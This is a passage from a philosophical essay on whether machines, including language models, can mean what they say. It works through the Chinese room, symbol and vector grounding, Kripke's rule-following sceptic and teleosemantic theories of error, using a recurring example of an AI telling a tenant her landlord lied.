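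Newman pointed out at the meeting that the new sentences come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. It can add *G* to *S*, find the corresponding sentence for the larger system, add that one, and continue. Turing had studied such sequences of systems in a 1939 paper that Polanyi admired. No such machine ever completes arithmetic, because any rule it uses to extend its axioms produces another formal system with a sentence that system cannot prove. But we have no reason to think that human mathematicians can complete it either.

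By Gödel's theorem, therefore, no consistent machine of this sort can derive every truth of arithmetic. To separate people from machines, Polanyi also needs the premise that, for any such machine, a person could recognise the truth it misses. No one has established this. The theorem also covers only consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. At the meeting Turing described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, goes back over the steps that led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this, and Turing replied that mathematicians do.

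Tarski's result has a similar limit. Suppose a language contains a sentence *L* that amounts to "*L* is not true", and that calling any sentence true is equivalent to asserting it. Then *L* is true if and only if it is not true. English seems to allow such a sentence, and its speakers have no agreed way out of the paradox. They can move to a metalanguage or ignore the problem, and a machine could do either. Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that a formal language can contain its own truth predicate, provided that some sentences, such as *L*, are neither true nor false. So Polanyi overstates Tarski's theorem, and his claim about our minds is unsupported.

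Even if these arguments had succeeded, we would have learned little about meaning from them, because they concern which truths a system can prove or state. The tenant does not need to follow Gödel's proof to know what "he lied to you" means.

Polanyi's argument about rules and judgment is stronger. Kant was right that we cannot apply every rule by consulting another one, but the shop scale also goes from state A to state B without looking up a rule in the table. A machine may also be able to acquire a talent that nobody can put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes experts who learn to classify insects over many years, from specimens as well as books. Programmers now use labelled examples to train machines to sort pictures of insects, without writing down the criteria. This does not explain what makes one way of applying a rule correct and another a mistake, but that needs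 explaining for people too.

In the same paper, Polanyi describes what it is like to use a word by comparing words to pointers. We rely on our awareness of a pointer to attend to what it points at, and if we look at the pointer itself, it means nothing. Someone who repeats "table" twenty times while attending to his lips and tongue will find that the meaning fades. Similarly, the tenant hardly notices the word "lied" because she is thinking about her landlord and the boiler. The comparison describes her experience well, but it does not explain what makes the word point at anything, so it cannot settle whether a machine's words could do so.

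### The man in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argues that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program. He had in mind the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story. Some researchers said that the machine literally understood the story.

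Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when he receives others, and he identifies them all only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it follows such rules, so a computer does not understand Chinese by following them either.

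Searle put the wider argument in the form of premises in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets it out roughly like this:

1. Programs consist only of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Human minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give anything content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

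The room is his evidence for the third premise. Suppose he copies out the Chinese characters for "he lied to you". He has not accused anyone. He doesn't know whether he has written an accusation or a recipe, and it would be unfair to blame him if the accusation is slander.

The most common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the paper and the stored characters, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. He adds that if we credit a system with understanding because it has inputs, outputs and a program in between, we may have to say that his stomach understands things too.

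This answer assumes that if a man does not understand something, no system inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not. David Cole points out that we could ask the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, and the replies would not be about Searle. If they express anyone's beliefs, the beliefs are not his, so his failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence about whether anything else in the room understands it. Neither objection shows that something else does. Searle is right that fluent answers cannot prove it, because the dispute is about whether they are enough.

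Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they argue that with a camera and arms it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle notes that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He also thinks adding a body would not help. He imagines himself inside the robot's head, receiving the camera's signals as more uninterpreted symbols. He would not know that they came from a camera, and he would still understand only his rules.

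Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, replied that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that other kinds might work. This seems fair. The robot reply concerns what the robot's states are about, and the man's ignorance does not settle that. If the robot had gone to the boiler and found a year's dust on the inspection panel, the dust would be one of the causes of its printing "he lied to you", whether or not the man inside had ever heard of boilers.

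Searle says that machines can obviously think, because our brains are machines and we think. But he claims that no machine thinks *just because* it runs a certain program, in the same way that writing down the right formulas doesn't make anything photosynthesize. In terms of the shop scale, he denies that the table of states could ever make the label mean anything, but he leaves open what a physical thing that fits a table might do. He can therefore agree that people are automata and that they mean what they say. His position still needs an account of the "causal powers" that brains have and programs lack, and he says little more than that they are biological and that other materials might have them too.

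Searle's critics think the power to mean something comes from the way a system's parts affect one another. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody of Searle's argument. A recipe is only symbols, and symbols are not crumbly, yet following a recipe can produce a crumbly cake. Likewise, running a program produces a physical process with causes and effects. Searle replies that the same program could run on water pipes, which he thinks plainly understand nothing. Not everyone agrees, and Searle's own view faces awkward cases. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. If Searle is right, she might say "he lied to you" after the last operation exactly as she did before the first, but mean nothing by it, even though neither she nor her friends could find a moment when anything changed.

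### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's complaint into a research problem, the symbol grounding problem. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad asked how the symbols in a system could have a meaning that belongs to the system. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his description of the alternative, a meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

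Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) says he also asked the narrower question of whether a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, leaving aside what it takes for the system to understand them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that his solution starts from our abilities to tell sensory inputs apart and to identify them. He proposed "iconic" representations for the first, which copy the way an object affects the senses, and "categorical" representations for the second, which keep only the features that members of a category share. A system could attach names to its categories and build all its other words out of these names. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

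Grounding words through sensors works much better for "zebra" than for "lied". A lie has no typical look and can sound just like an honest remark. Defining "lie" in terms of "say", "believe" and "false" would still require grounding "believe", and a camera cannot detect beliefs. This suggests that sensors alone are not enough to ground words of accusation, but it doesn't prove that a machine couldn't learn the word "lie", since children learn it somehow.

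Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general objection. When Harnad connects the word "horse" with a sensory image, he connects one representation with another, and he still has to explain why the image is about horses. The image may resemble a horse, but it also resembles a wooden model of one, and resemblance alone does not make one thing stand for another.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, sees a dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer. If the mind's symbols already have meaning when it begins computing, then some meaning must be inborn. If they start out meaningless, then no thought is yet about anything, and Müller holds that only a process that is already about something could ground a symbol. This last claim is doubtful. A baby does not have to decide that a certain brain state will stand for milk. If causes, or a history of learning,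 can connect a state with a thing without anyone intending it, then a system whose symbols start out meaningless could come to have meaningful ones.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Language models have revived the problem in a slightly different form. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called a vector, and training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next piece well. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "lied" is closer to "deceived" than to "boiler". These vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in older programs, because they reflect how people use the words. But they still seem to connect words only with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

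The best-known argument that such a system's words are meaningless dates from 2020, when language models were much weaker and learned only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, but it has never seen anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller thought it would manage small talk but fail when the islander asked for help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult.

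That prediction no longer holds. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they changed the story so that the islanders never notice the switch. They have since added that newer models more often handle images as well as text and work inside systems that use tools. The remaining claim in the octopus argument is that the signals, however good, are not about coconuts, because the octopus has never had anything to do with a coconut. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more generally that a system does not represent what its symbols mean if only statistical associations link its representations to one another and nothing links them to things in the world. On this view, the tenant supplies all the meaning in "he lied to you".

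But the octopus is indirectly connected to coconuts, because it learned from signals that the islanders sent partly because they had seen coconuts. The landlord's email and the gas company's records also have causes in the world. The question is whether such indirect connections are enough for meaning something by a symbol.

### Words that come with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models' words may refer to things in the world. They draw on Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that what a speaker refers to depends on more than what is in her head. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the difference. A schoolboy who has only heard Aristotle's name can ask who Aristotle was, because the name has come down to him through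 a long chain of speakers. If ants happened to trace the name in the sand, their tracks would refer to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a language model's words, unlike the ants' tracks, come from text that people wrote about the world. This history may be enough for the words to refer.

On this account, the word "lied" on the tenant's screen can be about lying even though the machine has never met a liar. But the history of English doesn't determine who "he" and "you" refer to on a particular occasion. Presumably the emails and the tenant's question do.

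But the shop scale's label, LIE, has a history too. An engineer copied it from English, so by the same reasoning it refers to lies, although the scale means nothing by it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and they do not claim to settle whether the model has the intentions that a member of a speech community may need. Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he breaks the chain of use that leads back to the emperor. A parrot that repeats "Napoleon" does not break that chain, but it is not clearly part of it either.

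In a 2024 paper on whether language models are more like libraries or librarians, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend the view that a model's text can get its meaning from human authors, as a photocopy does, even when the sentences are new. But they find that inheritance does not so easily explain cases where a model introduces a new name for a new thing. Suppose that, while sorting the landlord's emails, a model gives an unnamed contractor a nickname and uses it consistently from then on. No earlier speaker used the nickname for him, so either the tenant makes it refer to him by reading it that way, or the model's own activity does.

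The philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of meaning lets us state more exactly the difference between a word meaning something and a speaker meaning something by it. *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) uses this analysis, on which a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. A friend who tells the tenant "he lied to you" would normally meet these conditions, because she wants the tenant to take her word for it.

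Bennett argues that the language models of the time did not intend the meanings we might give their replies. But he thinks a machine could mean something, and he offers a mathematical account of how. On his account, intentions depend on goals, and goals depend ultimately on feelings, which natural selection gave to organisms. He suggests that engineers could simulate such feelings. Jonas's question of whether anything matters to the machine applies here too, since simulated feelings might matter to it no more than a set point matters to a sealed thermostat.

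### Taking the accusation at face value

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject this approach. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that advanced language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what a model does, such as that it answered a question or made a suggestion, rather than from a theory of meaning or the details of the computation. They then argue that if a model answered a question, it knew something and therefore believed it, and that if it acted, it had intentions. On this view, if the machine told the tenant that her landlord had lied, it meant what it said as a person would.

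Those who think a language model might mean something by its words argue that it is a fallacy to dismiss the model as "just" a text predictor. They have a good case, since the same reasoning would make a brain "just" a collection of cells that set one another off. They also object to tests that many humans would fail. A person who is unable to move, or who is often mistaken, can still accuse someone of lying.

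The starting point is much harder to accept. Someone might also say that the shop scale "told" the customer that the seller had lied, but nobody should infer that the scale knew it. Cappelen and Dever can answer that a language model does far more, since it can explain the accusation, quote the email and withdraw the charge if the tenant produces an engineer's receipt. These abilities are good reasons to take the ordinary description more seriously, but Searle's original question was whether any range of abilities is enough. He agreed that we would naturally credit a robot with thoughts if it behaved just like us, but said that we should stop once we learned that it merely followed a formal program. Cappelen and Dever think that learning this should not change our minds. *What General Intelligence Requires*, published the following year, takes the opposite view, because it holds that a system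 can produce apparently appropriate words merely by matching patterns in its training data.

We also can't settle whether a machine understands words by asking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words and, a few questions later, that it did not truly understand meaning as people do. Either answer could reflect what people have written about such programs, so neither is much evidence.

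### What could connect a vector with a lie?

Coelho Mollo and Millière return to Harnad's problem and claim less than Cappelen and Dever. They find that writers use "grounding" in at least five senses. It can mean a word's connection with something in the world, with perception and movement, with other words, with the common understanding that two speakers reach in conversation, or with a store of facts such as a medical database. They argue that only the connection with the world, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. They therefore think that giving a model cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it. A camera adds new representations, and we would still have to explain what these represent.

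Their own explanation has two conditions. The state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Text can help with the first condition, because what people write depends partly on how things are. For the second, they point especially to training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. If the raters prefer true answers, training will tend to keep internal states that help the model describe the world correctly, and not only those that help it continue a text.

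If this works, some state of the machine could be about lying, and not merely about the word "lied". But Coelho Mollo and Millière think grounded states are probably not enough for the machine to understand its sentence, know what it meant or perform any act of speech. The tenant would have received a sentence with some meaning of its own, but perhaps not an accusation from anyone.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) disputes even this modest conclusion. It accepts that referential grounding is the only one of the five that matters here, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that the raters usually read text as well. They may approve of an answer because it is true, or because it is confident and agrees with what they already thought, and many answers will be all three. Training would then keep a state that correlates with all three.

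Suppose a state inside the tenant's machine becomes active whenever someone's statement conflicts with a record, and training kept it because the raters liked the answers it led to. In most of the cases they saw, the person had in fact lied. The landlord's email activates the state. A week later, the letting agent admits he had told the landlord that the engineer had visited. The landlord had believed him, so what he told the tenant was false but not a lie. The state therefore misrepresented the landlord if it was about lies, but was accurate if it was about conflicts between statements and records. The machine's wiring and the text on the screen are the same in both cases.

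## How a physical system could be wrong

If the tenant's machine made a mistake about her landlord, one of its internal states was supposed to match something in the world and failed to. A complete record of the machine's voltages would include that state, the email that activated it and the sentence that came out, but nothing in it would be labeled a mistake. The same is true of a complete record of the landlord's brain. Anyone who thinks physical systems can mean things has to explain how some of their states could be wrong.

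The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why meaning seems to require the possibility of error. A state counts as a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. If nothing could make it false, it would rule nothing out, so it would not be about the weather.

On the simplest causal account of meaning, a brain state means whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. Suppose cats cause a certain state of Joan's brain, and one evening a small fox causes it too. Joan seems to have mistaken the fox for a cat, but on this account the state means "cat or small fox", so she is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor pressed it in 1987. The account would also make false accusations impossible. If "he lied" meant whatever causes a machine to print it, the sentence would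 be true whether the cause was a lie, an honest statement based on bad information, or a power surge.

### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes him describing it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

A woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks how she knows that this answer fits what she used to mean by "+". Perhaps she meant a different function, "quus", which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, states along these lines:

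*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

Her past answers cannot be that fact, because they would have been the same if she had meant quus. She might reply that she learned to add two heaps of marbles by pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction she gave herself in the same way, and a picture or feeling that the plus sign brought to mind would contain nothing about 68 and 57 either.

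The same problem arises for words of accusation. Suppose the tenant has never discussed boilers before. Everything she has called a lie also fits the invented word "quie", which applies to lies about anything except boilers and to honest remarks about boilers.

A more promising reply is that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone asked. *An Essay on Saul Kripke's "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language"* (1990) calls this kind of account the most plausible, and says Kripke aims most of his attack at it. One of his objections is that her dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, and some functions differ from addition only for numbers of that size.

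His other objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry when she is tired. To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and gets 115. If she means whatever function her answers follow, she means one that gives 115 for this sum, and she has calculated it perfectly. We want to say that she means addition and got it wrong, but her dispositions include the wrong answer as well as the right ones.

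A defender can say that only her dispositions in good conditions count, when she is alert and has plenty of time. Sciences often idealise this way, but here it is hard to say which conditions are good without first deciding what she means. Conditions that are good for adding are bad for "quadding", since they lead her to say 125. She would withdraw 115 if a friend pointed out the missing 1, which helps the defender somewhat because it shows that she does not treat every answer she gives as right. But a bullied pupil may also withdraw a correct answer, so the disposition to accept correction can go wrong too.

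Kripke also considers an adding machine. If a gear slips and the machine loses the 1, it will also give 115, and we will call that a malfunction. But Kripke says, in a passage quoted in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), that whether a machine malfunctions "is not a property of the machine itself as a physical object" but depends on the program its designer had in mind. A designer with unusual aims might have wanted the gear to slip.

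The same is true of the shop scale. Suppose its switch wears out and sticks in position B, so it now prints LIE for every light packet. The worn scale perfectly fits a different table of states, which has a single row for light packets. The shopkeeper will say the scale is broken, but nothing in its mechanism makes it a faulty example of the old table rather than a working example of the new one.

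The sceptic's challenge, however, is just as hard to meet for the woman as for the adding machine. Supposing she has a soul would not obviously help, since one would still have to say what made the soul mean addition. Kripke's Wittgenstein ends with what he calls a sceptical solution, on which no fact about the woman alone makes it true that she means addition, but other people are entitled to say that she does if her answers generally agree with theirs. This solution does not explicitly exclude machines. It also leaves unclear how a whole community could be wrong, which matters for words like "liar" because communities sometimes condemn honest people.

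### A job that a signal can fail to do

Naturalists reply that physical things can be supposed to do something without anyone supposing it. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood. On the usual account, this is because past hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them to survive and reproduce, and that is why there are hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did nothing to keep them in existence. Teleosemantics applies this idea to meaning. (Functions that rest on present self-maintenance, as in the account by Mossio and colleagues, are an alternative, but most of this work relies on history.)

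Fred Dretske began with information. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* actually obtains and, given suitable background conditions:

P(*C* | *R*) = 1

Indication in this sense cannot be false. When a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ring does not indicate that someone is at the door, even if it usually does. So Dretske proposed that *R* represents *C* if *R* has the *function* of indicating *C*. A state can fail to perform its function, so on this definition it can represent something that isn't there.

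He saw a difficulty in his own proposal. Some sea bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters is also downwards, into mud with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They seem to have made a mistake, but whether the magnets failed depends on what they are for. They failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

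In 1986 Dretske answered that only creatures that can learn have states with a definite content. A bacterium has one fixed way to find its mud, whereas an animal that learns can keep finding new signs of the same thing, such as a smell or a sound that goes with food. Since no finite list of signs can then be what the animal's state is for, the best candidate is the food. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning, when the state is still acquiring its meaning, and afterwards, when it can be wrong, and that nothing marks the change. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Barry Loewer's objection that learning stops at death, so every animal ends up with a finite list. Dretske's answer would also deny definite content to anything innate, and he later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

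Ruth Millikan looks instead at how a signal is used. On her account, a state has a certain content if it meets these conditions:

- One system produces the state and another responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together.
- The state belongs to a set of signals that correspond to conditions in the world by a general rule.
- Its content is the condition that it had to correspond to, by that rule, for systems like the responding one to do their job in the way that led to their survival.

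Her example of a simple rule is the slap of a beaver's tail, which corresponds to danger at the place and time of the slap. Other beavers dive when they hear it, and diving has helped them only when there was danger, so a slap without danger is false. Slaps need not be reliable, but they must have been right often enough for diving to benefit beavers overall.

The standard test case is the frog, which strikes at anything small and dark that moves across its field of vision, and so swallows a black pellet if an experimenter tosses it one. On Millikan's account, the frog's eye produces a signal, and its tongue and jaws respond. The tongue and jaws have the job of feeding the frog, and in the past they did this only when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food here", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

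Karen Neander disagrees, arguing that a sensory state represents *C* if selection favoured the sensory system for producing that state in response to *C*. She adds a condition so that the state represents the object and not the light that reaches the eye, because the system responds to the light only as a means of responding to the object. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to them. The signal means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet.

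| What the frog strikes at | If the signal means "frog food" | If it means "something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True |
| A black pellet | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | False | False |

Neander's reading fits the way scientists explain vision, but it needs another theory to explain representations of anything hidden behind the visible surface. Millikan's can give mental states implausible meanings, as Paul Pietroski tried to show with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. The kimu enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each dawn to see it. The trait spread only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley. Millikan has to say that the state red causes in them represents the absence of predators, even if no living kimu has ever seen a predator or could recognise one.

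What makes a remark a lie cannot be seen or heard, so lies are more like nutrients than like dark specks. A state that could represent only what directly triggers it might represent a hesitant voice or a contradiction in the files, but never lying. Neander's account covers only the senses, so it does not rule out a state that represents lying. But Millikan's account more easily explains how one could exist, since it could have persisted because of benefits it brought only when someone was lying.

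Some philosophers, including Dennett, accept that there may be no fact about whether the frog's signal means food or a dark speck. The signal can still be wrong even if its content is somewhat indefinite, because when the experimenter's hand triggers it, it is false on both readings.

Quus is a harder test, since evolution never rewarded anyone for the sum of 68 and 57 in particular. In a 1990 paper, Millikan answers Kripke with the hoverfly. A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. We could invent a rule that is the same except at some angle that no male has yet met. But the plain rule explains why his ancestors caught their mates, and the exception adds nothing to that explanation. So a male who turns the wrong way at a new angle breaks a rule he really has. A sceptic can rightly reply that the invented rule fits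 the ancestors' successes equally well. But a law of gravity with invented exceptions also fits all the evidence, and few people conclude from this that there is no fact about how stones fall.

### A duplicate with no past

Donald Davidson described the most awkward case for any historical theory in 1987. Lightning strikes a tree in a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules rearrange themselves into Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. He has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the usual account of functions his eyes are not for seeing and his brain states are about nothing. If he told a neighbour "you lied to me", he would mean nothing by it, although Davidson would have meant something by the same sounds in the same circumstances.

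Millikan and Neander accept this result. They compare it to the discovery that water is H₂O. Before chemists knew this, people could imagine water made of something else, but such water was never possible. Likewise, if having content means having a certain sort of history, we can imagine a Swampman with beliefs, but one could not exist. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics doubt that a theory can explain what beliefs are while allowing that there could be beliefs of a quite different kind.

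Others drop or loosen the requirement for a long history. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a part's function is to do whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have a function at once. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and from past contributions to a system's own survival, as well as from evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on Shea to suggest that a system with no evolutionary past can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and feedback stabilizes some of its patterns of response. On this view, Swampman's first accusation would have no content, but a later one might. It is odd for the meaning of his words to depend on how long he has existed, but no odder than it is for an infant's words to do so.

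### The coin machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett thinks this search for real meaning rests on a mistake, and he uses a vending machine to show why. In an essay that is also a chapter of his 1987 book, he describes an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters. When the device detects a coin of the right size, weight and metal, it goes into a state that Dennett calls Q. Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it into Q too, and we say that it has made a mistake. But it is a quarter-detector, rather than a quarter-or-disc-detector, only because of what its makers and owners want from it.

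Now someone ships the machine to Panama. For some years American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboa on the same blanks as the quarter, so the machine cannot tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside it has changed, yet a quarter-balboa is now the right coin and an American quarter counts as a fake. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect balboas, then it detects a balboa correctly the first time it accepts one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will once people have put it to use.

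Hardly anyone objects to this, because the machine is a tool. Dennett's opponents, including Fodor, Searle and Dretske, disagree with him when he applies it to people. He imagines that a man called Jones travels to a planet and sees a schmorse, an animal that only a trained biologist could distinguish from a horse. Jones has a thought about it. Dennett's opponents hold that there is a fact about whether Jones believes it is a horse, and is wrong, or believes it is a schmorse. Dennett holds that if the facts about Jones's history and present use don't settle which he believes, there is nothing further to discover.

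To support this, Dennett asks us to imagine that we want to live until the twenty-fifth century and have ourselves frozen inside a robot. For four hundred years the robot finds its own energy, avoids danger, makes plans and forms alliances with other robots. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the same is true of this robot, however cleverly it talks. But Richard Dawkins has described human beings as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's aims and meanings are only derived from its maker, ours are only derived from natural selection, and so are no more original than the vending machine's.

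This comparison conflates two kinds of dependence. The vending machine gets its meaning from people who already think about coins, and that meaning changes if they change their minds. Natural selection has no thoughts from which our states could get their meaning. Dennett agrees that it works without foresight and represents nothing. Natural selection may therefore have caused our states to have content, even though they don't depend on any interpreter to be about things, which is all that original intentionality requires. Most supporters of teleosemantics would describe their theory as an explanation of how original intentionality arises from things that have none.

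Dennett also draws a stronger conclusion, that if history fixes what our thoughts are about, we are not the final authorities on what we mean, and in some cases there may be no precise answer. Kripke found it bizarre to deny us that authority, since he thought he knew directly that he meant addition by "plus". Dennett replies that we cannot both be products of natural selection and have guaranteed access to our meanings, and he may be right that we lack the guarantee. A child who has only ever used "lie" for false statements may have no settled view about a man who tries to deceive someone and accidentally tells the truth, and perhaps there is no fact about whether her word covers what he said. But it clearly doesn't cover a sincere remark about the weather that turns out to be true, so her word still has a meaning that she can get wrong.

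### Does "correct" mean more than "true"?

So far, being wrong has meant failing to match the world or failing to do a job. Some philosophers think meaning requires more. Kripke complained that dispositions determine what the woman *will* say when someone asks for 68 + 57, whereas what she meant should determine what she *ought* to say. Paul Boghossian developed the point in an influential 1989 article on rule-following. He argued that if "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word only to green things, and this implies many truths about how one should use it.

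This suggests a short argument against the automaton:

1. If a system means something by a word, then it ought to use the word in some ways and not in others.
2. No physical fact about an automaton implies that it ought to do anything.
3. Therefore, no physical fact about an automaton makes it mean anything by a word.

Appealing to functions does not answer this argument. Supporters of teleosemantics regard the norms of function as descriptive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A pineal gland that fails to secrete melatonin has malfunctioned without neglecting a duty. So if premise 1 is true, Millikan's account of the frog leaves out something essential to meaning.

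Anandi Hattiangadi argued against the first premise in a 2006 article, *Is Meaning Normative?* She grants that a meaningful word has conditions of correct use, but she thinks "correct" here just means "true". A standard of this kind need not imply that anyone ought to do anything. A fairground may require children to be at least 1.2 metres tall to go on a ride, but it doesn't follow that a shorter child ought to be taller.

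Lying supports her side particularly well. Suppose the landlord knew that no engineer had come when he wrote that one had. His statement was false, and he probably ought not to have made it, but he did not misuse the word "engineer". His lie could work only because he used the word with its ordinary meaning. If meaning obliged us to say only true things, every lie would be a mistake in English.

Those who think meaning is normative can point to a different sort of error. A child who calls every false statement a lie, even an honest mistake, seems to be misusing the word, and her father may tell her she shouldn't use it like that. But this "should" appears to depend on her wanting people to understand her, since a spy who uses "lie" in a private sense as part of a code is doing nothing wrong.

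Boghossian later moved the norm from words to beliefs. People may have good reasons to say something false, but it seems that they ought to believe only what is true, and that nobody could understand belief without seeing this. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss replied in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) that rules of this kind cannot give beliefs their content. To be guided by a rule, a thinker must already have a thought about what it requires, and that thought needs content too. If the rule applies without guiding her, it doesn't explain what she thinks. Perhaps beliefs usually respond to evidence simply because a state that never did so wouldn't be a belief.

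Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss seem to be right, at least about words. Premise 1 is plausible if "ought to use" means only that some uses would be true and others false. But premise 2 is then irrelevant, because nobody has shown that physical facts cannot determine what would make a sentence true. The step from "there are no norms in physics" to "there is no meaning in automata" therefore fails. The mechanist still has to explain how physical facts determine truth conditions, as Dretske and Millikan tried to do.

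The norm in dispute concerns what it takes to apply a thick term such as "liar" correctly. The term also carries the judgement that lying is usually wrong, so this argument does not show that a machine could grasp everything in it.

### What training selects

Millikan and Dretske both allow learning to give a state its function, so a language model need not have evolved for its states to have functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for grounding, which include a history of selection. They now suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, even without human ratings. Their clearest case is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers have found states in such models that encode the board position and affect the moves they predict. If such a state registers a piece on an empty square and causes the model to predict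 an illegal move, there is a good case for calling the state wrong about the board, since training kept states like it because they matched the position.

Accusations are much less clear-cut than board games. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that models have serious difficulty meeting the selection condition. It concludes that training on text alone produces states that represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Cojocariu similarly objects that a language model gets its connection with the world from the people who rate its answers. In his view, teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms that feed and flee, and it loses its force when applied to a system selected for saying suitable things.

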